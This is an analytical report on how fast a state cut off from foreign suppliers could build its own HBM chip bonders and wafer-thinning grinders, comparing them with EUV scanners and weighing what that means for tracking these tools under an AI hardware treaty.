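# How quickly could a state cut off from suppliers build its own chip bonders and thinning tools?

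## What do bonders and thinning tools do, and why might a treaty track them?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed beside a processor. Because the stack is close to the processor and has many parallel connections to it, data arrives much faster than it would from memory elsewhere on the circuit board. AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, depend on this speed because they would otherwise sit idle much of the time, waiting for data. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), every major maker of AI chips, including Huawei, now uses HBM, and the memory accounts for about half the cost of producing such a chip.

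Building a stack of chips requires thinning tools, which grind silicon wafers very thin, and bonders, which attach one chip on top of another. A few firms, mostly in South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, supply most of these machines. The machines are simpler than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners, which print the finest circuits and are made only by the Dutch firm ASML. Governments that wanted to check compliance with an AI treaty could track the machines from their few makers to their few buyers. A government that wanted to escape the check could try to build the machines at home, so the check is more useful the longer that would take.

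### How a memory maker builds a stack

A wafer is a disc of silicon carrying hundreds of identical circuits, each of which is called a die once it is cut out. A packaging tutorial from SK hynix, the South Korean company that leads the HBM market, describes how wafers become stacks of dies. The first step is making the vertical connections, which the manufacturer does after building the transistors and before adding the metal wiring above them. It etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon, lines them with an insulator and a thin barrier metal, and fills them with copper by electroplating. It then polishes away the copper outside the holes. The remaining copper columns, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), will carry signals from die to die.

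Next the manufacturer forms small solder bumps on the front of the wafer. It then has to thin the wafer, but thin silicon warps, and the back still needs bumps of its own. So the manufacturer uses a temporary adhesive to glue the wafer face down to a second wafer, the carrier, which holds it flat while a machine grinds the back. Before the gluing, a blade trims the wafer's rim. Grinding would leave an untrimmed rim sharp, and a nick in it can start a crack that runs inward and ruins the wafer.

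Today's HBM dies are roughly one twenty-fifth as thick as conventional DRAM, according to *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026), an article from the American toolmaker Applied Materials. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the height of a finished stack of HBM4, the current generation, as 775 micrometres. Fitting sixteen dies within that height would leave less than 50 micrometres for each die and its joint.

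Once the back of the wafer has its bumps, the manufacturer detaches the carrier. This can crack the thin wafer or leave adhesive on it. The manufacturer then tapes the wafer to a frame and cuts it into dies. A bonder picks up these memory dies one at a time and stacks them on another wafer, the base wafer, whose circuits will form the bottom of each stack. It places each die so that its bumps meet those on the surface below.

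Companies differ in how they join the dies and fill the gaps between them. Samsung and Micron put a non-conductive film between the dies and press each layer together under heat, as Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM Options Increase As AI Demand Soars* explains, while SK hynix melts the solder by a process called mass reflow and seals the stack in a moulding compound in a single step. Filling the gaps gets harder as stacks grow taller and bumps smaller. Narrow gaps trap voids, which hold in heat and weaken the joints, according to *Thermal Management and Reliability Engineering of Advanced HBM Packages* (Do, Wee and colleagues, 2026).

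After moulding, the manufacturer grinds the base wafer to its final thickness and dices it into finished stacks. It tests each stack before shipping, because a faulty one found later would waste the costly package around it. By August 2026, SK hynix had twelve-die HBM4 stacks in production, while its sixteen-die stacks were still in qualification, the stage when a customer tests whether a product or tool is good enough for volume production.

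Thinning and bonding are a small part of a long manufacturing process and come at the end of it. Applied Materials' *HBM* counts about 19 extra materials-engineering steps on top of the roughly 700 that conventional DRAM needs. Good bonders would therefore be of little use to a state that lacked good DRAM to stack.

### From stack to accelerator

The memory maker sells the finished stacks to the company that assembles the accelerator, most often the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. TSMC's method, called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), uses an interposer, a piece of silicon that carries little besides fine wiring. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* describes the steps. TSMC places the processor and memory stacks side by side on the interposer wafer, heats the wafer in an oven to solder them to it, fills the gaps with resin and encases the assembly in moulding compound. It then turns the wafer over, grinds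 the interposer down to about 100 micrometres to expose the vias inside, and mounts the result on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board.

Engineers call this side-by-side arrangement 2.5D packaging. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes HBM joined to a processor by CoWoS as the basic design of all advanced AI chips. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* put TSMC's share of the world's CoWoS capacity at about 90% in December 2024. Making an accelerator therefore requires grinding and bonding at both the memory maker's plant and the packager's.

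### The three tool families and who makes them

A die bonder is a machine that picks up a die and attaches it to a substrate, a wafer or another die. The kind that matters most for HBM today is the thermocompression bonder (TC bonder), which uses heat and pressure to join dies through small solder bumps. The South Korean firm Hanmi Semiconductor took 71.2% of revenue from HBM bonders in the first three quarters of 2025, ahead of SEMES, Samsung's toolmaking subsidiary, with 13.1%, and ASMPT of Singapore and Yamaha Robotics of Japan with 5.6% each. *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* (The Asia Business Daily, 2025) reports these shares, which the research firm TechInsights compiled but Hanmi publicised.

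SK hynix uses TC bonders even though it relies on mass reflow. Hanmi sells TC bonders for both processes. TrendForce, a market-research firm, has reported that Hanmi was SK hynix's only supplier of them until ASMPT and Hanwha Semitech, another South Korean firm, won orders.

A hybrid bonder joins copper pads and the surrounding insulator directly, without solder bumps. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces extremely flat, cleans them, treats them with plasma and brings them into contact. The insulators stick together on contact, and heating then completes the copper joints. Some hybrid bonders join two whole wafers, and others place single dies on a wafer. Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* that bonding whole wafers is faster and gives better alignment, but a defect on either wafer can spoil the stack, whereas single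 dies allow the manufacturer to test first and discard the bad ones.

Leading HBM designs still use solder bumps, and hybrid bonding is still only on roadmaps. ZDNet Korea's *한미반도체, 세미콘 차이나서 2.5D TC 본더 첫 전시* (2026) reports that JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, was considering raising the permitted stack height from about 775 to 900 micrometres, which could delay hybrid bonding in volume production by five years. The Dutch firm Besi already has a strong foothold in hybrid bonding tools, according to a Korean newspaper report relayed by TrendForce. ASMPT competes with it, and Hanwha Semitech, SEMES and LG Electronics are developing machines.

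Thinning tools are grinders and polishers that thin a wafer to tens of micrometres so that its dies can be stacked. The best-known makers of grinders, DISCO and ACCRETECH, are both Japanese. Yole Group's *Semiconductor Back End Equipment Market Monitor* (2026) ranks DISCO first for the first quarter of 2026 in back-end equipment, the machines that turn finished wafers into packaged chips. That category also includes dicing saws, moulding presses and bonders, so the ranking is weak evidence of DISCO's share of the grinder market.

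### Why track them, and what could go wrong

A treaty that limited AI hardware would need something to count, and these tools are plausible candidates because they have few suppliers, the machines are few enough to list individually, and every accelerator that uses HBM contains stacks assembled by a bonder. MarketPublishers, a reseller of market studies and a weak source, gives 152 HBM bonders sold in 2024 at about $1.2 million each. Hanmi's revenue and market share for 2025 imply a market of nearly $350 million in nine months, or about 290 machines at the same price. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but both suggest annual sales in the hundreds. The toolmakers also know a good deal about where their machines are and what they do, since they keep staff at their customers' sites. Hanmi had about 60 engineers at SK hynix before it recalled them in a dispute over the orders to Hanwha.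 Grinders are less useful to track than bonders because ordinary chips need thinning too. Even a complete register of bonders would be only one verification layer, one of several independent checks that together show whether a state is keeping an agreement.

The register covers only machines sold by known suppliers, so it misses any bonders a state builds for itself. The other parties would have time to notice and respond if building them took a decade, but if a competent engineering firm can do it in eighteen months, the register mostly records the behaviour of states that never intended to cheat.

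### Four achievements that news reports run together

Much of the confusion about how fast a country can replace foreign tools comes from the word "developed", which can mean any of four things.

The earliest stage is a prototype, a machine that has bonded dies on its maker's own premises. Production can come many years later. Hanmi launched a hybrid bonder for HBM in 2020 and, according to ZDNet Korea, is aiming for its use in mass production in 2029 or 2030. Some of that delay reflects low demand rather than technical difficulty, since memory makers had little reason to switch while solder bumps still worked.

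After building a prototype, a supplier still has to get the tool qualified on a customer's own line, even if it has experience with other tools. Hanmi already led the world in HBM bonders when it set out to sell machines for 2.5D packaging, but it still had to pass a Taiwanese foundry's trials. Its machine had passed by September 2026, as 이 (2026) reported in *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보*, and was the first South Korean tool of that kind to do so.

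After qualifying one machine, a national programme would still need dozens or hundreds of bonders that perform alike, along with spare parts and people to service them. Even Hanmi, the market leader, has warned that demand for its machines could outstrip supply from 2027 (Hsiao, 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag*).

The last stage is production at good yield, meaning that a high share of finished units work. Wang found that even Samsung, which has made HBM for years and owns a bonder manufacturer, was struggling in late 2024 to qualify its most advanced HBM with Nvidia. Announcements of new processes often don't show that a company has reached this stage. SK hynix, for example, did not disclose the yield when it verified a twelve-die stack made by hybrid bonding, as Zafar noted on the technology site Wccftech.

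Only production matters for a treaty, because a prototype adds no accelerators to anyone's stock. Replication time therefore means the time from a state's decision to build its own tools until those tools support production at a stated scale and yield. Any estimate has to state both, because making enough stacks for ten thousand accelerators a year at a 50% yield is much easier than making enough for a million at a yield that a commercial firm would accept.

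### What the United States restricted in December 2024

Most of the evidence on replication comes from China, which has been working under export controls. On 2 December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, issued a new set of rules. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) described them as a way to impair China's production of chips for weapons and AI. According to CSIS, the rules barred sales to China of HBM with more than 3.3 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre, which excludes everything newer than HBM2, a generation from 2016. They also restricted advanced tools for making TSVs and added 140 companies to the Entity List, whose members can buy American goods only under licence. For the chipmaking equipment they list, the rules also cover foreign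 machines that contain even one chip made with American equipment. Japanese and Dutch firms exporting from their own countries are exempt as long as their governments apply equivalent controls, but South Korean firms have no such exemption.

China seems to have been able to buy at least some bonders despite export controls. AI Frontiers notes that the rules left hybrid bonding equipment uncontrolled. TrendForce (2025) relayed a Korean newspaper's report in April 2025 that Chinese memory makers were ordering more TC bonders, though orders alone don't show whether the machines were foreign or Chinese. ZDNet Korea reported that in March 2026 Hanmi was exhibiting its new 2.5D bonders in Shanghai and preparing to supply them to a Chinese foundry that had asked for them. Chinese toolmakers have therefore been developing bonders while their customers could still order from Hanmi, the world leader.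 A state that was truly cut off would have more reason to hurry, but fewer foreign machines to learn from.

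## How demanding are these machines compared with an EUV scanner?

Bonders and grinders are far easier to build than EUV scanners. An HBM bonder has to place a die within about 2 micrometres of its target, whereas an EUV scanner has to align patterns to within about a nanometre, in a vacuum, using light that most materials absorb. Bonders and grinders are difficult to build for other reasons. A bonder has to place each die accurately while heating it by hundreds of degrees and cooling it again, a thousand or more times an hour, and a grinder has to remove about 95% of a wafer without cracking the rest.

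### One bonding cycle

Several toolmakers publish specifications for their TC bonders. Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced* describes an earlier machine for stacked memory, and Besi's *9800 TC next* a newer one for assembling chips on interposers. Kulicke & Soffa's *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016) gives the company's targets for its bonder for the end of that year. ASMPT describes its current machine on a product page, *FIREBIRD TCB*, and in a white paper by its chief scientific officer, Eitan's *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal* (2026).

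All these figures come from sales literature, so they probably describe good conditions rather than typical factory conditions. Most of the placement figures are three-sigma values, so about 99.7% of dies should land within them.

| | Besi 8800 | Kulicke & Soffa, 2016 target | ASMPT FIREBIRD | Besi 9800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement accuracy | ±2 µm | ±1.5 µm after bonding, ±1.0 µm with glass dies | ±2.0 µm | 0.5 µm, glass on glass |
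| Rotation | – | ±0.015° after bonding | ±0.01° for larger dies | 0.001°, glass on glass |
| Tilt | ±2 µm over 10 mm | 2 µm over 20 mm | 3 µm over 33 mm | under 1 µm |
| Force | 3–250 N | 0.5–500 N | 0.1–300 N | up to 500 N |
| Heating per second | 200 °C | 350 °C | – | over 200 °C |
| Cooling per second | 100 °C | 150 °C | – | over 75 °C |
| Dies per hour | up to 1,000 | about 1,000–1,700 in demonstrations | – | up to 2,500 |

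The cycle begins with the diced wafer on its tape. The machine lifts off one die, turns it over and passes it to the bond head, the heated tool that joins it to the stack. The main risk here is breakage, because the die is thinner than a human hair. Kulicke & Soffa wanted its machine to handle dies 30 micrometres thick, and Besi's newer machine takes dies thinner than 25.

Next, one camera photographs the underside of the die from below, and another photographs the place where the die will go from above. In Besi's 8800, each camera's field of view is only 2.0 by 1.6 millimetres. Software finds marks in the two images and calculates how far the die has to move and turn. Since neither camera captures both surfaces, the distance between the cameras has to be known very precisely, because any error in it becomes an error in placement.

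The bond head then shifts and rotates the die into line. Even a tiny rotation error matters because it moves the die's corners. The corner of a die 10 millimetres square is about 7 millimetres from its centre, so a rotation of 0.015° moves it by almost 2 micrometres, which is more than the same machine's whole placement tolerance. At 0.001°, the figure for Besi's newer bonder, the corner moves by about 0.12 micrometres.

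When the head presses the die down, the two surfaces have to be parallel. Otherwise the bumps on one side get squashed while those on the other may not connect at all. Besi's 8800 has two motors just for setting the tilt, and ASMPT's *FIREBIRD Series* advertises a system that corrects tilt in real time. The force has to be right too, and Kulicke & Soffa specified it to within 1% or 0.25 newtons, whichever is larger. Once the solder melts, the machine also has to control height, because liquid solder barely resists and a head controlled by force alone would squeeze it out sideways. The newer Besi bonder holds height to within 1 micrometre, even though the head expands as it heats up.

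Heating also upsets the alignment the machine has just achieved. Silicon expands by about 2.6 millionths of its length per degree. If a 10-millimetre die is 200 °C hotter than the wafer beneath it, the extra expansion moves each edge outward by about 2.6 micrometres. Engineers can allow for this only if the temperature is the same each time and even across the die. Besi's newer heater keeps the temperature across its face within 2.5 °C of the set value under steady conditions.

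Kulicke & Soffa's figures suggest how much error the bonding process adds to the machine's own. In 2015 its bonder placed glass test dies to within 1.0 micrometre, but real dies only to within 2.0 micrometres after bonding. The 2016 target was 1.5 micrometres for real dies and still 1.0 for glass. The company therefore planned to reduce the error added during bonding, and Besi's figure of 0.5 micrometres for glass on glass is a poor guide to the accuracy of finished HBM.

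The hot metal must also be free of oxide, because oxide stops solder from making a good joint. Besi's newer machine can surround the die with nitrogen containing less than 100 parts per million of oxygen. Some bonders clean the metal with formic acid vapour, but Eitan warns that this can leave salt crystals, which cause voids in the material that later fills the gaps. ASMPT sells a system that uses plasma instead, so Eitan has an obvious interest in criticising formic acid.

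Finally the head cools until the solder hardens, releases the die and goes back for another. Heating and cooling take up much of the cycle. In Kulicke & Soffa's example, which used a non-conductive film between the dies, heating took 40% of the time and cooling 31%, while alignment took 5%. The film adds to the cooling time because it becomes tacky when warm, so the head normally has to cool below 80 °C before it can pick up the next die. The company found a way to pick up the die at 150 °C, which raised the output of a two-headed machine from 1,236 dies an hour to 1,726.

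A state building its own bonders could tolerate a slow heater. If its machines heated and cooled at half the rate in this example, each cycle would take 71% longer, so the state would need 71% more machines for the same output. That would be a serious handicap for a company competing with Hanmi, but a government that wanted accelerators badly enough could pay for the extra machines. Extra machines wouldn't make up for poor accuracy, because they would produce bad stacks too.

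### Adding up the errors

An accuracy limit of 1.5 micrometres is a reasonable, slightly strict requirement for bonders making today's products. ASMPT describes 2.0 micrometres as proven for sixteen-layer HBM. DKSH's *HANMI*, a distributor's page, lists Hanmi bonders at 2 micrometres, with 1.5 as an option on some models. EIN Presswire's *Domestic AI Chip Breakthrough* (2025), a press release from a Chinese bonder maker, puts the requirement for assembling accelerators by CoWoS at 1.5 micrometres or better.

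Engineers check whether a design will meet such a limit by drawing up an error budget, a list of everything that can push the die off target. Suppose the measurements of the die's position and the target's position each have an error of 0.5 micrometres. Heat shifts the die by 0.8 micrometres, the motors miss their commanded position by 0.6, and the die slips by 0.5 as the solder melts. These numbers are invented but plausible three-sigma values for a machine of this class.

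Simple addition gives 2.9 micrometres, almost twice the limit. But that total would need all five errors to be large and to point the same way at the same moment. If they are independent, they partly cancel most of the time, and the right way to combine them is to square each one, add the squares and take the square root:

√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.8² + 0.6² + 0.5²) = √1.75 ≈ 1.3 µm

So this machine would meet the limit with a little to spare.

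Improving one part of the machine reduces the total error only modestly. Halving one of the 0.5-micrometre errors lowers the total from 1.32 to 1.25 micrometres, or about 5%. Halving the largest error, the one from heat, lowers it to 1.13 micrometres. The largest error counts most because the errors are squared before they are added, but the other four still combine to more than a micrometre.

By the same arithmetic, a state copying the bonder could use one or two inferior components. The error of the camera that measures the die could rise from 0.5 to 0.86 micrometres, an increase of more than 70%, and the bonder would still just meet the limit. But the state could not use inferior components throughout, because the total error would exceed 1.5 micrometres if all five errors grew by just 14%.

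One reason not to rely too heavily on this margin is that the errors may not be independent. If the machine's frame warms up during a shift, it can disturb both the cameras and the bond head, and errors with a shared cause add up directly. If the heat error and one of the camera errors always point the same way, together they come to 1.3 micrometres, and the machine's total error rises to 1.6, which is over the limit. A designer who has measured each part separately can miss this.

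The other reason is that the limit is getting tighter. Eitan expects ASMPT's placement accuracy for sixteen-die stacks to improve from under 2 micrometres to under 0.8. In the budget above, the heat error alone would use up the 0.8. To get under it, the designer would have to cut every error by about 40%. A state that copied today's bonder would still be behind, though that matters less if it is content to make today's HBM.

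### Thinning the wafer

A new 300-millimetre wafer is about 775 micrometres thick. Thinning it to 40 micrometres means removing about 735 micrometres, and the machine has to stop at the right depth across the whole wafer.

In a modern grinder, the wafer spins on a table while a spinning wheel studded with diamond grit moves down into it. The DISCO DGP8762 has three spindles for successive stages. Typically, a coarse wheel quickly removes most of the silicon, leaving a layer of scratches and tiny cracks. A finer wheel then removes that layer and leaves a shallower one. The third spindle can carry a polishing pad for stress relief, which removes the remaining damage that could make the silicon bend or split. DISCO says dry polishing greatly reduces breakage and warping.

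Memory makers sometimes want grinding to leave a very thin damaged layer, because it traps stray metal atoms that could otherwise harm the circuits, an effect known as gettering. DISCO sells a polishing process and a fine grinding wheel that are meant to keep this effect while leaving the die strong. It also claims stable grinding to less than 25 micrometres, which is thinner than today's HBM needs. A newcomer that buys or builds the spindles would still need trials with the memory maker's own wafers to learn how much damage to leave.

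Grinding a wafer evenly is harder than grinding it thin. Engineers measure evenness as total thickness variation, the difference between the wafer's thickest and thinnest points. In this kind of grinding, it depends largely on the angle between the wheel and the table. The angle must be accurate to about 0.0004°, even while the wheel is pushing against the silicon, to keep the thickness from changing by more than 1 micrometre between the wafer's centre and its edge, 150 millimetres away.

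Grinding a wafer to an even thickness depends on the glue and the carrier beneath it as well as on the grinder. A simple grinder controls the combined height of all three layers, so if the glue is 2 micrometres thicker on one side, the silicon there ends up 2 micrometres thinner. An uneven carrier has the same effect. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Rise Of Thin Wafer Processing* reports that a glass carrier with low thickness variation costs almost twice as much as a silicon one of equal quality. But removing the carrier with an ultraviolet laser requires glass, because the light has to pass through it.

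HBM wafers are also harder to thin because they have copper vias buried in them. A grinding wheel that reaches the copper can smear it across the silicon and contaminate the wafer. Manufacturers can avoid this by stopping the wheel a few micrometres short and exposing the copper with a gentler method, such as chemical polishing. All the variation in the wafer, the glue and the vias must then fit within those few micrometres.

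Cracks and warping become worse as the wafer gets thinner. Below about 50 micrometres a wafer is flexible, according to Fraunhofer ENAS's *Temporary wafer bonding and wafer thinning*. DISCO's newer grinder is available with a sensor that detects when the wheel is pressing too hard, so the machine can avoid breaking the wafer. An and Zhao warn that warping becomes a bigger problem as stacks grow from twelve layers to sixteen. Breaking a wafer this late in the process is also expensive.

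Thickness errors carry over into the finished stack. If each of sixteen dies is 1 micrometre too thick, the stack is 16 micrometres too tall. If the dies are instead off by about 1 micrometre at random, some too thick and others too thin, the typical error in the stack is only about 4 micrometres, by the same square-root rule as before. A small constant bias in a grinder can therefore cause a larger error in stack height than a bigger random error would, but it is easier to find and correct.

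Hwang and Park (2025), in *Advanced back grinding of semiconductor wafers using an angle-feedback TTV compensation controller*, describe a grinder they built in-house. A laser sensor measures the variation in thickness while the wafer is still on the machine, and the controller uses the measurements to correct the grinding. This is decent evidence that a competent research group could apply the principles, but much weaker evidence that it could supply a memory factory.

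### What an EUV scanner needs that these machines don't

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and no lamp produces enough of it. ASML says its scanners make it by shooting droplets of molten tin through a chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that gives off the light. The latest commercial sources do this 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML is moving to 100,000 droplets a second, with three pulses for each, and that splashes of tin were one reason EUV took years to become ready for production. A bonder has no comparable light source, since its cameras work with ordinary coloured lamps.

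The scanner's optics are just as exotic. Lenses would absorb EUV light, so the scanner uses mirrors instead. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* says that each mirror has more than 100 layers and is smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. Air also absorbs EUV light, so the mirrors sit in a vacuum chamber, along with moving parts and a light source that sprays tin. Bonding needs at most a pocket of clean nitrogen around the die, and grinding takes place in air.

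A scanner's equivalent of placement accuracy is overlay, which measures how well one printed layer lines up with the layer below. Overlay for ASML's NXE:3800E is 0.9 nanometres, even when different machines print the two layers, according to van Gerven in *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*. A placement accuracy of 1.5 micrometres is more than 1,600 times as large, though the two measures aren't identical. The scanner also has to maintain this overlay while processing more than 220 wafers an hour. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* describes wafer tables that float on magnets and accelerate at up to 7 g, with sensors that check their position 20,000 times a second to within 60 picometres, less than the size of a silicon atom.

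The laser that drives an EUV scanner's light source has more than 450,000 parts, according to a figure from the German laser maker TRUMPF relayed by *Supply chain geometry*, an online guide to the chip industry. There seems to be no published parts count for a bonder, but weight gives a rough comparison. Besi's newer bonder weighs about 7.8 tonnes and DISCO's grinder about 6.9, while an EUV scanner weighs about 150 tonnes and costs about $200 million. The scanner's weight and price come from a weak source, a set of study cards on regantih's personal website. *Inside ASML*, on manishklach's personal site, gives a price of €350 million for the newest type of scanner.

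A TC bonder costs far less than an EUV scanner. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3* put an advanced one at about $1.25 million. According to TrendForce, Hanmi's chairman said in July 2025 that hybrid bonders, which need much finer alignment, cost over 10 billion won, more than twice as much as his company's TC bonders. That suggests a Hanmi TC bonder costs up to about 5 billion won, or roughly $3.6 million. At these prices, one EUV scanner costs about the same as 55 to 160 TC bonders.

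SemiAnalysis also compares the TC bonder with the simpler flip-chip bonder, which places dies face down without heating and pressing each one until it joins. A flip-chip bonder costs about $450,000 and places 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour, while a TC bonder places 500 to 1,000. A country whose firms already make flip-chip bonders can start from their motors, cameras and software, and mainly has to add heat, force and finer alignment. A country trying to build an EUV scanner has no similarly cheap, widely available machine to start from.

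More firms make TC bonders than EUV scanners, which is consistent with bonders being easier to build. ASML is still the only seller of EUV scanners, although China reportedly has a prototype. TRUMPF's *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips* describes how ASML developed the technology with Zeiss and TRUMPF. At least seven firms make TC bonders: Hanmi, SEMES, ASMPT, Yamaha Robotics, Hanwha Semitech, Besi and Kulicke & Soffa. Hanmi's large market share therefore reflects its commercial success more than any unique ability to make the machine.

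The most fundamental difference may be that a bonder's problems are easier to solve separately. In manishklach's account, EUV took thirty years partly because engineers had to solve five problems at once, including source power, mirrors, tin contamination, and stage accuracy. Even perfect mirrors are useless without enough light, and a stronger source doesn't help if its tin ruins the mirrors. A team building a bonder can begin with a slow machine that bonds larger bumps, sell it for less demanding work, and improve the heater and cameras later. A state is therefore much more likely to get something useful early on.

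### Keeping the accuracy for months

The remaining difficulty is consistency. A bonder that places 1,000 dies an hour and runs 95% of the time, the uptime Besi claims for its 8800, makes nearly 700,000 bonds a month.

The error budget leaves little room for drift. The imaginary machine had a total error of 1.3 micrometres against a limit of 1.5. If its errors follow a bell curve, about one die in 1,500 lands outside the limit in a given direction, and about 1% of sixteen-die stacks contain such a die. If the machine then drifts until every die lands half a micrometre to one side, about one die in 85 misses the limit, and 17% of stacks contain at least one. The factory would lose all of those stacks if one badly placed die is enough to ruin a stack.

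These machines can easily drift by half a micrometre. Hanmi builds its bonders on cast iron to reduce vibration, but a metre of cast iron grows by about 10 micrometres for every degree it warms, so a temperature change of a twentieth of a degree in the wrong place would cause that much error. The machines also drift as heaters age, camera mounts settle and, in grinders, the wheel wears down with every wafer.

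Established makers have worked hard to catch such changes. Besi's 8800 checks its own accuracy against a reference kit, and it stops and raises an alarm when any monitored value leaves its permitted range. A portable sensor lets technicians compare temperatures across machines so that a recipe developed on one bonder works on the next, which is essential in a factory with dozens of them. ASMPT says it has more than 500 TC bonders in mass production, which gives its engineers a long record of how the machines fail. A new maker would have to build that record by running its own bonders in a factory, and some faults, such as a heater that slowly starts to heat unevenly, might take months to appear.

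## Which parts inside the tools would be hardest to replace?

The bonder's fast ceramic heater and the grinder's air-bearing spindle seem the hardest parts to replace, though a state that prepared in advance could probably get around both. Few toolmakers make every part themselves, so even a state with good drawings of a bonder would need a source of parts. If only a handful of firms could make an essential part, that part would be a second-tier chokepoint, because controlling it would limit who could build the tool. EUV scanners have at least two, the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from TRUMPF. Bonders and grinders have no parts as scarce as these.

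### Motors, encoders and cameras

The bond head of Besi's 8800 alone has seven powered axes. Three position and rotate the die, two control the bonding stroke, and two set the tilt. Precise machines often use linear motors, which work like ordinary electric motors unrolled flat. Coils push directly against a row of magnets, so there is no screw or belt to stretch. A motor with its rails and moving table is called a stage. Aerotech in the United States, PI in Germany, Akribis in Singapore and Han's Motor in Shenzhen all sell precision stages. China also makes most of the world's neodymium magnets, which these motors need, so it would be hard to cut off from linear motors.

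Chinese toolmakers also design stages for their own machines. One makes direct-imaging machines, which use light to print circuit patterns without a mask, and claims 15% of the world market for the circuit-board version. In its 2026 draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing, the company says its own technology covers precision stages and alignment, both of which a bonder also needs. But a company selling shares has an incentive to make its technology sound complete, and designing a stage is easier than making every bearing and sensor inside it.

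An encoder measures the stage's position, using a reading head that tracks the lines on a finely ruled scale. Heidenhain in Germany, Renishaw in Britain and Magnescale in Japan are leading makers, and their best encoders resolve a nanometre or less. Chinese firms such as Yuheng Optics also make encoders, though it is unclear whether any match the best foreign ones. A TC bonder has little need for encoders that good. If a cheaper encoder added an error of 0.1 micrometres, a hundred times the resolution of a good one, the total in the imaginary bonder's error budget would rise from 1.323 to 1.327 micrometres.

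A cheap scale may also be wrong by several micrometres over a long movement. If the error is the same every time, engineers can measure it once and have the software subtract it. This doesn't work for errors that change as the scale warms up, so a worse encoder needs better temperature control.

A motion controller reads the encoders thousands of times a second and adjusts the current to each motor. Besi developed its own new hardware and software for this, and advertises shorter delays and better control of the head's path. Toolmakers can also buy controllers from specialists such as ACS Motion Control in Israel or Googol Technology in Shenzhen. A slow controller would blur the pattern in an EUV scanner, which prints while its tables are moving, but a bonder can wait for the head to settle. At 1,000 dies an hour, each die takes 3.6 seconds, so an extra 0.2 seconds of settling would cut output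 by about 5%.

The cameras can be fairly ordinary. The 8800's field of view, 2.0 by 1.6 millimetres, has the same proportions as a sensor with 1,280 by 1,024 pixels, an old and inexpensive format. With that sensor, each pixel would cover about 1.6 micrometres. Software can usually find the edge of a mark to about a tenth of a pixel by averaging along its length, or about 0.16 micrometres here. Basler in Germany and Keyence in Japan sell industrial cameras, and Hikrobot in Hangzhou sells models with many times as many pixels as that sensor. The lens matters more, because the image must stay the same size when a die sits slightly too high or too low. Factories use lenses that do this to inspect phone screens and circuit boards.

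Universities own machines with this kind of precision. The University of Leeds' *Packaging and bonding* lists a die bonder with an alignment accuracy of 0.5 micrometres, a force range of 0.2 to 400 newtons and a heated head. The machine is semi-automatic, which makes it unsuitable for volume production, but it shows that good optics, fine positioning and controlled force are available well outside the memory industry.

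### Heaters and force sensors

The heater is harder to replace. It sits directly behind the tool that holds the die, and it has to stay flat under pressure as its temperature rises and falls. A bonder placing 1,000 dies an hour heats and cools its heaters more than 8 million times a year. They are usually made of aluminium nitride or silicon nitride, ceramics that conduct heat well but not electricity. A metal track on or inside the ceramic produces the heat. Metal and ceramic expand by different amounts, so repeated heating can eventually crack the part or break its electrical contacts. Besi advertises a redesigned tool holder that resists thermal stress and has better contacts, which suggests that these were weak points.

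Kyocera in Japan and Watlow in the United States are established makers of such heaters, but the basic technology is not new. *Advanced Ceramic Heaters Improve IC Packaging and System Performance* (2007) reports that chip packaging then typically required heating at 100 °C per second to between 400 and 500 °C, with the temperature held to within 2 °C. Besi's 8800 heats twice as fast, a modest advance for nearly twenty years.

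Display makers use similar equipment to attach flexible circuits to screens. INGS's *Display-related equipment* describes a Japanese machine whose head heats from room temperature to 450 °C in 2 seconds, or more than 200 °C per second, and presses with up to 2,000 newtons. It heats as fast as Besi's bonders and can press much harder. But the head takes 30 seconds to cool to room temperature, and the machine's placement accuracy is only 4 micrometres. A chip bonder's head doesn't have to cool that far between dies, so the 30-second figure overstates the difference in cooling. Even so, a state that bought display equipment for its heaters would probably have to develop better cooling.

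Heaters are also sold separately. Cerameric's *SEMIXICON Aluminum Nitride (AlN) Pulse Heater* advertises one for flip-chip assembly and wafer bonding, with a built-in temperature sensor and two cooling mechanisms. A memory maker would most want to know whether the heater would last for millions of cycles, which a sales page can't show.

Slow heaters can still make good joints. For a heater that warms up more slowly than the plate beneath it, York University's *Proccess guidelines* (2019), written for a laboratory bonder, suggest keeping the heater hotter between bonds or starting the plate later, so that the two surfaces expand together. One recipe applies heat for 20 seconds, so a single-headed machine using it could make at most 180 bonds an hour, even if everything else took no time. Matching one commercial machine that makes 1,000 an hour would take at least six such machines.

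Uneven heating is a bigger danger than missing the target temperature, because it can bend the die or leave some of the solder unmelted. A heater that missed its target by 10 °C would have little effect on alignment, moving the edge of a 10-millimetre die by only about 0.13 micrometres. So a state could manage with a heater that needed replacing every month, but not with one that heated unevenly.

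Force sensors are much easier to obtain. Most measure how far a piece of metal bends under load. Kistler in Switzerland and FUTEK in the United States make precise ones, and Keli Sensing in Ningbo makes load cells for industrial scales. Kulicke & Soffa specified a tolerance of 0.25 newtons for small forces, which is the weight of about 25 grams and enough for a kitchen scale to detect. A bonder's sensor has to respond much faster, but toolmakers can also estimate force from the current in the motor.

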